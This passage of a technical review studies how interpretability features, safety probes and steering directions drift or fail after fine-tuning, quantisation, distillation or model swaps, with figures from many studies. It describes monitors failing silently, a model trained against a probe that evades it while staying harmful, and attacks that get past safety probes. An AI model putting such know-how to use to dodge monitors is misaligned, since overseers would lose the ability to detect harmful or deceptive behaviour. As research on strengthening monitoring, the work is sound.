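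The team's case study on refusal gives stronger evidence of drift because it tests causes. They ranked the base SAE's features by how much more each fired on harmful requests than on harmless ones, once in the base Gemma-2-2B model and once in the chat model. Only 5 features were in the top 64 of both lists. They then used each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction.

Removing the approximation built from the chat list cut the share of safe answers to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%. Adding it made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. The approximation built from the base list had much weaker effects. Removing it left about 70% of answers safe, and adding it caused refusals less than 5% of the time. Some of the difference between the lists may come from the prompt format. The team read the chat model's activations at the end of its chat template,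 but the base model has no template, so they read its activations at a line break.

### What happens to a "deception feature"

Researchers might name a feature "deception" because it fires on stories about con artists in the base model. In the chat model, the same feature might fire on harmless role play, giving false alarms to an operator who still watches it. It might also fail to fire when the model misleads a user, because other features now fire instead, and the operator would miss the deception. In the refusal study, someone who used the base model to choose 64 features to watch would have missed 59 of the chat model's top 64.

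A feature's name therefore describes only what a tool detects on one checkpoint. To see whether the name still fits in a new model, researchers can read the texts that activate the feature most strongly there, and measure misses and false alarms on labelled examples. If they also claim that the feature causes a behaviour, they need to repeat the intervention on the new model. The most dangerous shortcut is to treat an inactive "deception" feature in the new model as evidence of honesty, since the feature may have drifted and no longer track deception.

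Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, cite earlier work to support their assumption that a feature usually represents the same concept after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a small set of mathematics problems and found that 100 features accounted for 25% of the total change. Removing the features that had changed most quickly lowered the model's accuracy in mathematics, while removing random features did not. This is good evidence that the changed features matter for mathematics, but the experiment did not test whether each one still represented the same concept.

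Even a short fine-tune can change which features fire. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) started from an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B, which makes the experiment closer to a customer's fine-tune than comparisons of base and chat models are. After Chopra trained the model on 2,000 examples of a reasoning task, its activations in a late layer had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals, but its SAE features had a similarity of only 0.557. Training on 2,000 refusals of harmful requests gave similarities of 0.980 for the activations and 0.707 for the features.

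A cosine similarity of 0.96 is a larger difference than it sounds. It corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees, at which two activations of equal length differ by 28% of that length. A feature in this SAE fires only above a threshold, so a moderate shift can turn it on or off. Chopra treats the drop in feature similarity as a genuine change in the model's representations. The representations certainly changed, but the thresholds may exaggerate how much.

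Reusing an SAE seems riskiest in late layers. In Chopra's reasoning experiment, feature similarity was 0.874 in an early layer and 0.557 in a late one. *DLM-Scope* (2026) finds a similar pattern in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in masked words instead of going from left to right. An SAE trained on the base model worked about as well in the instruction-tuned model as that model's own SAE at every layer tested except the deepest.

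The type of training also affects how a model's features change. Shi, Han and colleagues (*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, 2026) trained the same base models on the same data, once by imitation of example answers and once by reinforcement learning. They compared the results using a dictionary shared across several models (described in its own section below). In both cases, most features were common to the base model and the fine-tune, but imitation quickly added many specialised features, while reinforcement learning largely preserved the base model's features.

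*SAEPO* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 94.3% to 97.1% of the base model's 1,000 most active features were still among the 1,000 most active. This is encouraging for reusing an SAE on common features. But features for deception or sabotage should rarely fire on mathematics and code, so they would probably not be in the top 1,000 to begin with.

Small changes can also accumulate. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) follows models through five generations of training on model-written text. SAEs trained beforehand fitted each generation worse than the last. Training the SAEs further removed most of the reconstruction gap, but classifiers that used only a few SAE features still performed worse than before, while those that used all the features did not. The information was still there, but it was no longer concentrated in the same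 few features, which are the ones a person would inspect.

Compression can also make an SAE fit a model poorly, even without further training. Pruning makes a model smaller by setting some of its weights to zero. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applies Google's published SAE for Gemma 3 1B to pruned copies of the model. On the original model, the SAE left 1.1% of the variance unexplained. With half the weights removed, that rose to 2.4% under a pruning method called Wanda and to 7.7% under a simpler method that removes the smallest weights. The simpler method also cut the average number of active features from 11.4 to 4.5. Both methods removed the same share of weights, so an operator could not have used that share to judge how well the SAE still worked.

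### Evidence that fine-tuning reuses mechanisms

Many safety claims are about mechanisms rather than features, and early studies suggested that fine-tuning mostly leaves mechanisms in place. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used small models on artificial tasks so that they would know what each model had learned. One model learned mainly to count the letter "a" in a string, and the team then fine-tuned it to count "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could keep counting a's and add one.

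The model took this shortcut and seemed to have lost the old skill. When Jain and colleagues had fine-tuned with a small learning rate (small changes to the weights at each step), removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the skill. They call such a thin layer of change over an old ability a "wrapper".

Researchers found something similar in small models that write children's stories. They trained one model to stop writing plot twists, until only 12% of its stories had one. A control model that had never seen twists in pretraining also wrote them in 12% of its stories. After 30 steps of training to write twists, the first model included them in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%, so the first model had probably kept much of the ability it seemed to have lost.

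These results suggest that if a model is found to have an ability before fine-tuning, that finding still applies afterward, even if the fine-tuned model no longer shows the ability. They also give reason to doubt findings that training removed an ability. Jain and colleagues warn that safety training may be a wrapper of this kind, which a developer could accidentally strip away while fine-tuning for an unrelated task. However, the models they studied were tiny, and higher learning rates changed them more deeply.

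Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied a larger model, Llama-7B, on a task that requires remembering which object is in which box. They looked for the attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, that were responsible for this ability. With the other heads disabled, 72 heads matched the full model's accuracy of 66%. The team then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B and compared the results with each full model's accuracy. The heads reached 97% of that accuracy in a chat model, and 89% and 88% in two models trained on arithmetic.

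The arithmetic models had improved at the task, reaching 82% accuracy, and the old circuit could not account for all of the improvement. When the team searched these models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original ones. The original heads still tracked the objects after fine-tuning, but other heads now did so too. This matters for safety because an operator who disables a known mechanism to block a behaviour is assuming that no other mechanism can produce it.

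### Refusal changes more

Refusal is less stable than object tracking. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared truthfulness and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. They extracted a truthfulness direction from the base model and used it to flip the Instruct model's judgements of whether statements were true. This worked about as well as using the Instruct model's own direction, with differences of at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a complete flip. Post-training also hardly changed where the model stores facts.

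The refusal direction did not carry over in the same way. Adding the Instruct model's own refusal direction made it refuse 100% of harmless requests, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. Removing its own direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction left them at 95%. Adding a direction from another fine-tune of the same base, trained only on example answers, made the Instruct model refuse 98% of harmless requests, and removing that direction left refusals of harmful requests at 36%. A finding about refusal in one fine-tune may therefore hold partly in another fine-tune of the same base, and an examiner who tested only the addition would overestimate how well it transfers.

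In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) asked whether the training method itself shapes how a model refuses. They trained three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B) to refuse harmful requests, using three separate methods: imitating example answers, imitating examples with written reasoning before each decision, and ORPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. In all three models, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those produced by the other two methods. The version trained on reasoning was the most distinct.

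The parts responsible for refusal also differed. Nguyen and colleagues located them by activation patching, which swaps activations between runs on harmful and harmless prompts and measures how the model's tendency to refuse changes. In Llama trained by imitation, the strongest effect came from a single attention head, which worked against refusal. In Llama trained with reasoning, it came from an MLP block (a part that processes each token separately), which promoted refusal. With ORPO, the effect was spread over many MLP blocks. In Qwen, MLP blocks had the strongest effect under all three methods, so the pattern also depends on the architecture.

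The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because ORPO needs pairs of answers and so its training set was different and smaller. The team also used the same random seed throughout, so they could not measure how much two models trained by the same method would differ. Even two runs of one finished checkpoint gave different results on 18 of 256 harmless prompts. The finding that reasoning gives a distinct refusal direction is the most convincing, because it appeared in all three models. The rankings of individual parts are less certain, especially in Gemma trained by imitation or ORPO, where they changed a lot when the team resampled the prompts.

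These results are compatible with the evidence for reuse. Galichin and colleagues could control refusal in a chat model using features from its base model, so the chat model may well refuse by combining those features in a new way. Nguyen and colleagues add that the combination depends on the training method. Object tracking, stored facts and representations of truth mostly form in pretraining and change little afterwards. Refusal develops mostly during post-training, where developers' methods differ and often change between releases.

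A developer who fine-tunes a known base model can therefore reasonably expect it to represent truth or track objects in much the same way as before. An account of how the model refuses needs retesting whenever the post-training method changes, even if the model refuses just as often. A hidden goal learned in post-training would probably be more like refusal than object tracking in this respect, but these studies did not test for one, so they don't support assuming that a finding of no hidden goal still holds after fine-tuning.

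## What happens to a probe when its model is updated

Refitting a probe after every model update requires labelled prompts and new tests, so operators often leave the probe and its threshold frozen. Three studies from 2026 tested frozen probes on updated models. Their results differ on how often an update damages a probe's ability to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, and the latest study shows that a threshold can fail even when the ranking hardly changes.

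### Quantisation and adapters

Duan tested changes that operators make themselves, on two small chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes had four tasks: detecting harmful requests, detecting personal information, telling unsafe requests from safe ones that sound alarming, and recognising high-stakes situations in synthetic prompts. Each probe read the activation at the last token of a prompt in chat format, at one of six fixed layers. Duan trained five probes for every combination of model, task and layer, each on a different 85% of the training prompts. Duan then scored the same test prompts again on each updated version of the models, with up to 12 kinds of update per model. This gave 2,520 test cells, each for one probe on one updated model.

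Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop, and an AUROC below 0.70 after the update as a failure.

| Update | Test cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights only, with calibration (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations to 8 bits | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
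| Adapter applied at run time | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Adapter merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| Adapter trained on a 4-bit model (QLoRA) | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

An adapter did almost the same damage, and to nearly the same probes, whether it was merged into the model or kept separate, so how an operator serves an adapter hardly matters here. Training an adapter on a 4-bit model did the most damage, although storing the model in 4 bits did little damage by itself.

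Other measurements also suggest that quantisation has a small effect. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) followed Duan's set-up on two Qwen2.5 models. Quantisation lowered the average AUROC of ordinary probes by at most 0.003 in the 7-billion-weight model and 0.036 in the 3-billion-weight one. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) measured how clearly certain concepts are separated in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The largest change after quantisation to 8 or 4 bits was 4.4%, for harmful content. But none of these measurements held a threshold fixed, so an operator can't infer from them that a quantised model keeps the same rate of false alarms.

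The probe's task mattered about as much as the update. Over all updates, probes for personal information had large drops in 57.1% of cells, compared with 35.9% for harmful requests, 21.0% for high-stakes situations and 7.9% for telling unsafe requests from alarming but safe ones. Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow property of a text's surface, which fine-tuning displaces more easily than a broad property like harmfulness. Some of the adapters were trained to make the models remove personal information, so they may have changed what the probe was reading.

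The number of cells makes this evidence look broader than it is. The 1,680 cells with adapters come from only two models with four adapters each, and the five probes in each group share most of their training data. Duan treats the cells as independent, so the confidence intervals are too narrow. The contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning appears in both models and is large enough to remain clear with wider intervals, but the exact percentages might differ considerably in other models.

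### A rotated direction that still separates prompts

Tsatsos found much smaller losses, even though the updates were much larger. Each of the four base models, which had 7 to 32 billion weights, had two successors, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model from DeepSeek. DeepSeek made the reasoning models by distillation, fine-tuning each base model on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek's stronger model R1.

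Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. Tsatsos tested each probe on types of prompt excluded from its training, and chose the layer using only the base model's training prompts. When the base model's probes were applied to the successors, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. On OR-Bench, a separate set of harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

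The safety direction, which runs from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe ones, had rotated considerably in the successor models, by 17 to 35 degrees. Under distillation, directions built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts.

A short calculation shows why a rotation of this size costs so little. Suppose the safe and unsafe activations form two equal round clouds, and let d be the distance between their centres divided by their spread. A probe that points straight from one centre to the other has

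AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A probe at an angle θ to that line keeps only d·cos θ of the separation. An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to d = 1.81. After a rotation of 30 degrees the separation is 1.81 × 0.866 = 1.57, and the AUROC is still 0.87.

On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved, more than the 82% to 86% that the angles predicted. Some of the rotation was therefore probably in directions that don't affect the probe's score.

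This result is encouraging for reusing probes, but it only measures ranking. At the default threshold of zero, the base-model probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but harmful-sounding OR-Bench prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled models.

### The threshold can fail while the ranking holds

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested probes at a threshold that an operator might use. For each update, they trained linear probes on the older model to detect harmful prompts, picked the layer where the probe ranked prompts best, and set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then applied the same probe to the newer model, at the same layer and threshold. They tested 16 updates between publicly released models, two of them with two sets of prompts, for a total of 18 cases.

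In ten cases the false-positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by more than half. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and by Duan's criteria none of the 18 probes had gone stale. The table shows seven of the cases. The ratio is an average over 1,000 splits of the benign prompts into one set for setting the threshold and another for testing it.

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts detected, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
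|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base → chat | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base → chat | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base → first post-training step | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B → Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base → chat | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last post-training step | 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
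| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 → v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the top row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. A service that handles a million benign prompts a day would go from about 10,000 false alarms to about 151,000. The operator would at least notice, because users would complain. The bottom row is more worrying because nobody would have had a reason to complain. After that update, the probe missed nearly two thirds of harmful prompts, up from about a quarter, and raised fewer false alarms than before.

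Only one case failed in that direction, too few to say how common such failures are. The overall failure rate is also uncertain. Eight of the ten rises came from the first nine cases, which Shire and Kim chose without a rule fixed in advance. In those cases, they gave the chat models text without a chat template. They chose the other nine by a rule fixed before scoring, used chat templates for the chat models, and found three failures. Because the kind of update and the prompt format both changed between the two sets, the study can't show which explains the difference.

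Shire and Kim also trained adapters on the Mistral base model. Those trained on safety data disturbed the threshold far more than those trained on general instructions. After 25 steps on one safety dataset, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after general training. Longer training didn't make the error larger, so an operator can't assume that a brief fine-tune is harmless. They did only one training run for each dataset, however.

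### Estimating the new rate from two numbers

In the invented example near the start, lowering every score by the same amount left AUROC unchanged but moved a harmful prompt's score below the threshold. Multiplying every score by the same positive number also leaves AUROC unchanged, because the scores stay in the same order, but it can change the share of prompts above the threshold.

To estimate that share, suppose the scores of benign prompts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The false-positive rate at a threshold T is the part of the distribution above T:

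false-positive rate = 1 − Φ((T − μ) / σ)

Write μ₀ and σ₀ for the values before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ for those afterwards. The update multiplies the false-positive rate by

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁) / σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀) / σ₀)]

Shire and Kim call this kind of description a two-moment model, because the mean and the standard deviation are enough to compute it.

Suppose benign scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 2.326 gives a false-positive rate of 1%. If an update turns every score s into 1.2s + 0.5, the benign scores then have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.2. The threshold is now (2.326 − 0.5) / 1.2 = 1.52 standard deviations above the mean. About 6.4% of benign scores exceed it, so G is about 6.4. The shift alone would have raised the false-positive rate to 3.4%, and the wider spread alone to 2.6%.

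If the scores of harmful prompts had mean 2.5 and standard deviation 1 before the update, AUROC is 0.96 both before and after it, because 1.2s + 0.5 preserves the order of the scores. But the update has the same effect as lowering the threshold on the old scores from 2.326 to 1.52, so detection rises from 57% to 84%, much as it did for the Mistral base model. An update that turned s into 0.9s − 0.5 would instead reduce detection to 26% and false alarms to less than 0.1%, again without changing AUROC.

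Real scores are not exactly normal, so Shire and Kim also tested the idea without that assumption. They shifted and stretched the old benign scores to match the new mean and spread, then counted how many crossed the threshold. In the second group of updates, this matched the real change in the false-positive rate within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 combinations of update and layer. Many of those rates had hardly changed, however. Among the 22 that had changed more, 77.3% matched, but only 40.9% did when the scores were shifted without being stretched. Most of the change in the false-positive rate therefore comes from changes in both the mean and the spread of the scores.

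AUROC also hides losses that come from changes in the order of the prompts. It is the detection rate averaged over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, so losing every detection at rates below 1% would lower it by at most 0.01. In Duan's tests of probes for harmful requests, the median fall in AUROC was 0.024, but the median fall in detection at a 1% false-positive rate was 10 percentage points. Each test set had only about 150 benign prompts, so a 1% rate means one or two of them and a single result is very noisy. The median over 630 cells is more reliable. Moving the threshold can't recover this loss, because some harmful prompts now score below the highest-scoring benign ones.

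### Why Duan found losses that the others did not

Small adapters did more harm to the ranking than distillation on 800,000 examples, which seems odd. The kind of update doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Shire and Kim found a median fall in AUROC of about 0.009 across nine adapter runs, while Duan's median for run-time adapters was 0.037.

Part of the gap comes from what the probes had to detect. The other two studies tested only probes for harmful requests, while nearly half of Duan's large drops (360 of 768) came from probes for personal information. Duan's most stable probes used XSTest, the same prompts as Tsatsos. They had large drops in 50 of 630 cells, and even if all 50 followed adapter training, that would be only 12% of the cells with adapters. But using XSTest doesn't guarantee a stable result, since Bakker and Louizos also used it and found average losses of 0.05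 to 0.10 after training Qwen2.5 models on a few hundred examples of refusals.

The token position that a probe reads is a more promising explanation. Duan used only the last token of the prompt, which in a chat format is usually part of the template. Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of raw text, and Shire and Kim averaged them over the whole prompt or the whole user message. An average depends less on any single position. The model begins its answer right after the last position, so training that changes how it answers may well change the activation there most. *Before the Last Token*, a study of attacks that get past safety probes, provides some support. It found that signs of an unsafe request often appeared earlier in the prompt but were not available to a probe at the final token.

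Shire and Kim also tested the last position. After the first post-training step of OLMo-2, AUROC fell by 0.048 at that position, whereas it had risen slightly when they averaged over the message. This is the most direct evidence that the position matters, but they also chose the layer again for that test, so the position may not be the only cause of the difference.

Layer choice probably matters less. Duan, Bakker and Louizos included layers that an operator wouldn't choose, whereas Shire and Kim picked a layer where the probe worked well. Shire and Kim did find falls in AUROC of up to 0.106 at other layers, but only two of 156 combinations of update and layer met Duan's criteria for a large drop or a failure. The chat format isn't enough to cause the losses either, since AUROC held when Shire and Kim used chat templates and averaged over the user's message.

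Shire and Kim do not explain the difference, because the studies vary in model, data, task and amount of training all at once. An experiment that kept Duan's adapters and changed only the tokens the probe reads would resolve much of the uncertainty. Until someone runs it, an operator whose probe reads the last token of a chat prompt should treat Duan's figures as the better guide.

### Checking a probe after an update

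An operator who kept the benign prompts used to set the threshold can run them through the new model and count how many the probe flags. This measures the false-positive rate directly and needs no new labels. But with 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the expected count is only ten, and chance will often move it anywhere from 4 to 17. The estimate G uses the scores of all 1,000 prompts instead of the few near the threshold.

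Shire and Kim compared several checks on the 156 combinations of update and layer in their first group of updates. They counted a combination as damaged if its false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC, by Duan's criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| Count of stored benign prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
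| Estimate G from mean and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| General test for any change in the scores (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The count and the estimate work about equally well for this purpose, and both are far better than AUROC. The general test flags nearly half of the harmless updates because scores can change in many ways that don't affect the threshold.

Similar activations and high classifier confidence can also be falsely reassuring. On a common measure of similarity between two models' activations, where 1 means a perfect match, the base versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 scored at least 0.993 at every layer, yet the false-positive rate tripled. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* reports that simulated drift in a safety classifier's inputs cut its AUROC from 85% to 50%, which is chance level, while its average confidence fell by only 14%.

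The result of re-scoring benign prompts holds only for prompts like the stored ones. When Microsoft updated Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's false-positive rate rose by a factor of only 1.2 on general benign prompts, but by a factor of 2.2 on XSTest's safe prompts that sound alarming. To measure how many harmful prompts the probe now misses, the operator needs labelled harmful prompts. Old ones can be reused, since a request for a poison recipe is harmful whichever model receives it. Shire and Kim also showed that whoever controls an update can defeat some checks that use no labels, so labelled harmful prompts are particularly valuable when the operator doesn't trust the update's source.

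Duan tried to predict which probes would go stale without running the updated model. The predictor used facts such as the kind of update, the layer and the probe's original accuracy. It ranked the risks better than simple averages from past updates did, even for kinds of update it had not trained on. The advantage nearly disappeared for a model it had not trained on. Duan recommends using the predictor only to decide which probes to test first.

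### Repairing a probe

If only the threshold has failed, the operator can set a new one. In the worked example, raising it from 2.326 to 1.2 × 2.326 + 0.5 = 3.29 restores both the 1% false-positive rate and the 57% detection rate. On real models, Shire and Kim recomputed the threshold from the new scores of 1,000 stored benign prompts. The false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine cases of the first group.

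Detection didn't always return to its old level, since the ranking of prompts had also changed slightly. After the Mistral base model became a chat model, the repaired probe detected 35.1% of harmful prompts, down from 39.6%. The stored prompts must also all be benign. With a 1% target, ten harmful prompts among 1,000 can take up all the places allowed above the threshold, which pushes it higher than almost every prompt's score. In that situation the repaired probe detected less than 2% of harmful prompts.

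An operator who has kept no benign prompts might set the threshold using live traffic, so that the probe flags the same share of it as before. This works while the mix of traffic stays the same. If harmful prompts rise from 1% to 5% of traffic, this method raises the threshold as though the increase came from drift in the model. In Shire and Kim's tests, detection then fell to between 20% and 32%.

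The operator can also correct the activations before they reach the probe. A common design first standardises each number in the activation by subtracting its average over the training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation. After an update, the operator can recompute those averages and deviations on the new model. When Shire and Kim did this with the original training prompts, half of which were harmful, false positives were 1.01 to 1.71 times the target. When they used live traffic that was 99% benign, false positives rose to 5 to 24 times the target. The probe's zero point had been midway between the harmful and benign prompts, and the new averages moved it to the middle of the benign ones.

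Duan's preferred repair is realignment. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fits a matrix A that approximately maps each new activation to the old one, so that A·φ_M′(x) ≈ φ_M(x). The frozen probe then computes h(A·φ_M′(x)). Of the 216 cells Duan tested, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them. Maps fitted on mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the improvement depended on a real correspondence between the two models.

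Duan used a lenient definition of repair, under which a probe only had to recover half of its lost AUROC or reach an AUROC above 0.70. The typical result was much better. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15, then recovered to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally.

Even a successful realignment can leave the threshold wrong. Shire and Kim tested this in 27 cases, the 18 described above and their nine adapter runs. When they fitted A by ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large entries, the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. When they allowed only rotations and reflections, this happened in 13. After realigning a probe, an operator should measure the false-positive rate again and probably reset the threshold.

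The most thorough repair is to retrain the probe on the new model's activations. Across 42 cells in Duan's tests, this recovered a median of 98.1% of the AUROC that the old probe had lost. Retraining can reuse the old labels if the probe detects a property of the prompt, but a probe that predicts the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, needs new ones. Tests of the old probe, for example against attacks or on long prompts, don't automatically apply to the retrained one.

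An operator can also choose a probe that is less sensitive to updates. Bakker and Louizos described each prompt by the angles between its activation and those of a fixed set of example prompts, and trained the probe on those angles. When they combined six layers, fine-tuning lowered AUROC by 0.001 to 0.042, compared with 0.048 to 0.098 for ordinary probes. Using the angles at one layer helped on the smaller model but did more harm than good on the larger one in all four kinds of update, so much of the benefit probably comes from combining layers. They reported AUROC for these updates, which doesn't depend on the probe's threshold, so an operator would still need to check the threshold separately.

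### When the probe is part of the training

The updates discussed so far damaged probes by accident. A developer can also train a model to score better on a probe, for instance by rewarding answers whose activations the probe classifies as honest. This could shape what the model computes as well as what it writes. But a monitor may stop being reliable once it becomes a training target, as Wehner and Fritz (2025) point out in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*.

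*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this with two models that comply with harmful requests, a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusals removed and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. At each step the model wrote answers, a probe scored the activations z at each token, and training reduced the loss

max(0, 1 + z) + β · KL

Here a positive z means "harmful", so the first term is zero when z is at or below −1. The KL term penalises the model for drifting from its original predictions on ordinary conversations, and β sets the strength of that penalty.

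When the probe was frozen, its part of the loss went to zero, but the answers remained harmful, scoring above 0.40 on a standard measure of harmfulness for every model and type of probe. Training had moved the model's activations to the safe side of the probe's boundary without changing its behaviour enough. This can happen easily because a linear probe measures only one direction, so the activations can shift along it while the harmful content remains in other directions.

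The results were much better when the researchers kept updating the probe on the model's current activations. Harmful compliance fell substantially, with little loss of general ability. In a separate experiment, they trained the reasoning model Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonesty. On a test of whether the model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

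The researchers then trained new linear probes on the finished models, which reached AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the scores of 0.88, 0.89 and 0.99 on the original models. Training against a probe didn't erase the information about harmfulness and dishonesty from these models. This counts against the view that developers should never train on interpretability signals, although stronger or longer training might hide more.

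Behaviour improved, but the models trained against harmfulness probes almost never refused outright. Some reinterpreted the request, so that a question about a bomb produced a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many answers were broken text. The honesty training didn't have this problem.

A developer who trains against a probe cannot cite that probe's low scores as evidence that the model is safe, because the training would have produced low scores whether or not it was. The evidence has to come from the model's behaviour or from a probe that played no part in training. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview directly on its feature readings. If it had, then for the same reason, low activation of a "deception" feature in the final model would have been much weaker evidence of safety.

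## Carrying a tool to another model with a fitted map

Duan repaired probes after an update by fitting a linear map between the two versions' activations. Researchers have also fitted such maps between models from different companies, whose activations can have different numbers of dimensions. If probes and steering directions still work after the move, a developer who replaces a model could keep them instead of rebuilding them from labelled examples. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues tested this on 110 pairs of models in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026).

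### Fitting the map and testing the tool

The source model supplies the tool, and the target model receives it. Researchers run the same unlabelled prompts through both models and record an activation for each prompt at a chosen depth. They use ridge regression to fit a matrix W and an offset that predict the target's activation from the source's. To carry a steering direction across, they multiply it by W. The offset cancels because a direction is a difference between two activations.

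A probe can also use a map in the opposite direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fit a matrix M and an offset b that predict the source's activation x_S from the target's activation x_T. The old probe's score is then

w·x_S ≈ (Mᵀw)·x_T + w·b

so Mᵀw serves as the probe in the target. Leaving out the constant w·b would shift every score relative to the threshold.

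Researchers test the carried tool against one built in the target from labelled examples. They also test random directions of the same size, because any strong enough push can change a model's behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues measure success by the recovery ratio:

R = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_native − E₀)

For refusal, E is the share of harmless requests that the target refuses when the carried direction is added. E₀ is the share it refuses with no direction added, and E_native is the share with its own direction. If a model refuses 2% of harmless requests with no direction added, 62% with its own and 32% with a carried one, then recovery is 50%. Recovery is above 100% if the carried tool works better than the target's own, and below zero if it works worse than no tool.

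### Results for 110 pairs

Armstrong and colleagues used 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion weights, and carried three tools between every ordered pair. The tools were a refusal direction, a direction that scores candidate answers by correctness (tested on two question sets, ARC and TruthfulQA), and a probe for whether a review is positive. They left out Mistral-7B as a target for the refusal direction because it refuses only 9% of harmful requests to begin with, which leaves 100 pairs for that tool.

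| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal recovered | Correctness recovered, ARC | Correctness recovered, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 arithmetic problems | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions, plus prompts of the tool's kind from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Ordinary questions, plus prompts from the tool's own datasets | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
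| Control: random source direction, ordinary questions | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

The best carried probes matched the targets' own sentiment probes, which averaged 89.5%. For refusal, the fourth row used 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts, but recovery was also 102% with 16 of each. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the 16-prompt test with five random draws for each pair. Recovery was at least 80% in 97% of the 500 runs and 44% in the worst.

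With these extra prompts, the models' size and family made little difference to how well refusal steering transferred. A direction from Llama-3.2-1B steered Llama-3.1-70B with 101% recovery. With the map fitted only on ordinary questions, average recovery ranged from 12% to 81% across target models.

The pairs most like a model update are four base models and their chat versions. From base to chat with the extra prompts, recovery was 99% on TruthfulQA, 101% on sentiment and 80% on ARC. These figures come from a single run. They exclude refusal because base models don't refuse reliably enough to test it.

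### Why the choice of prompts matters

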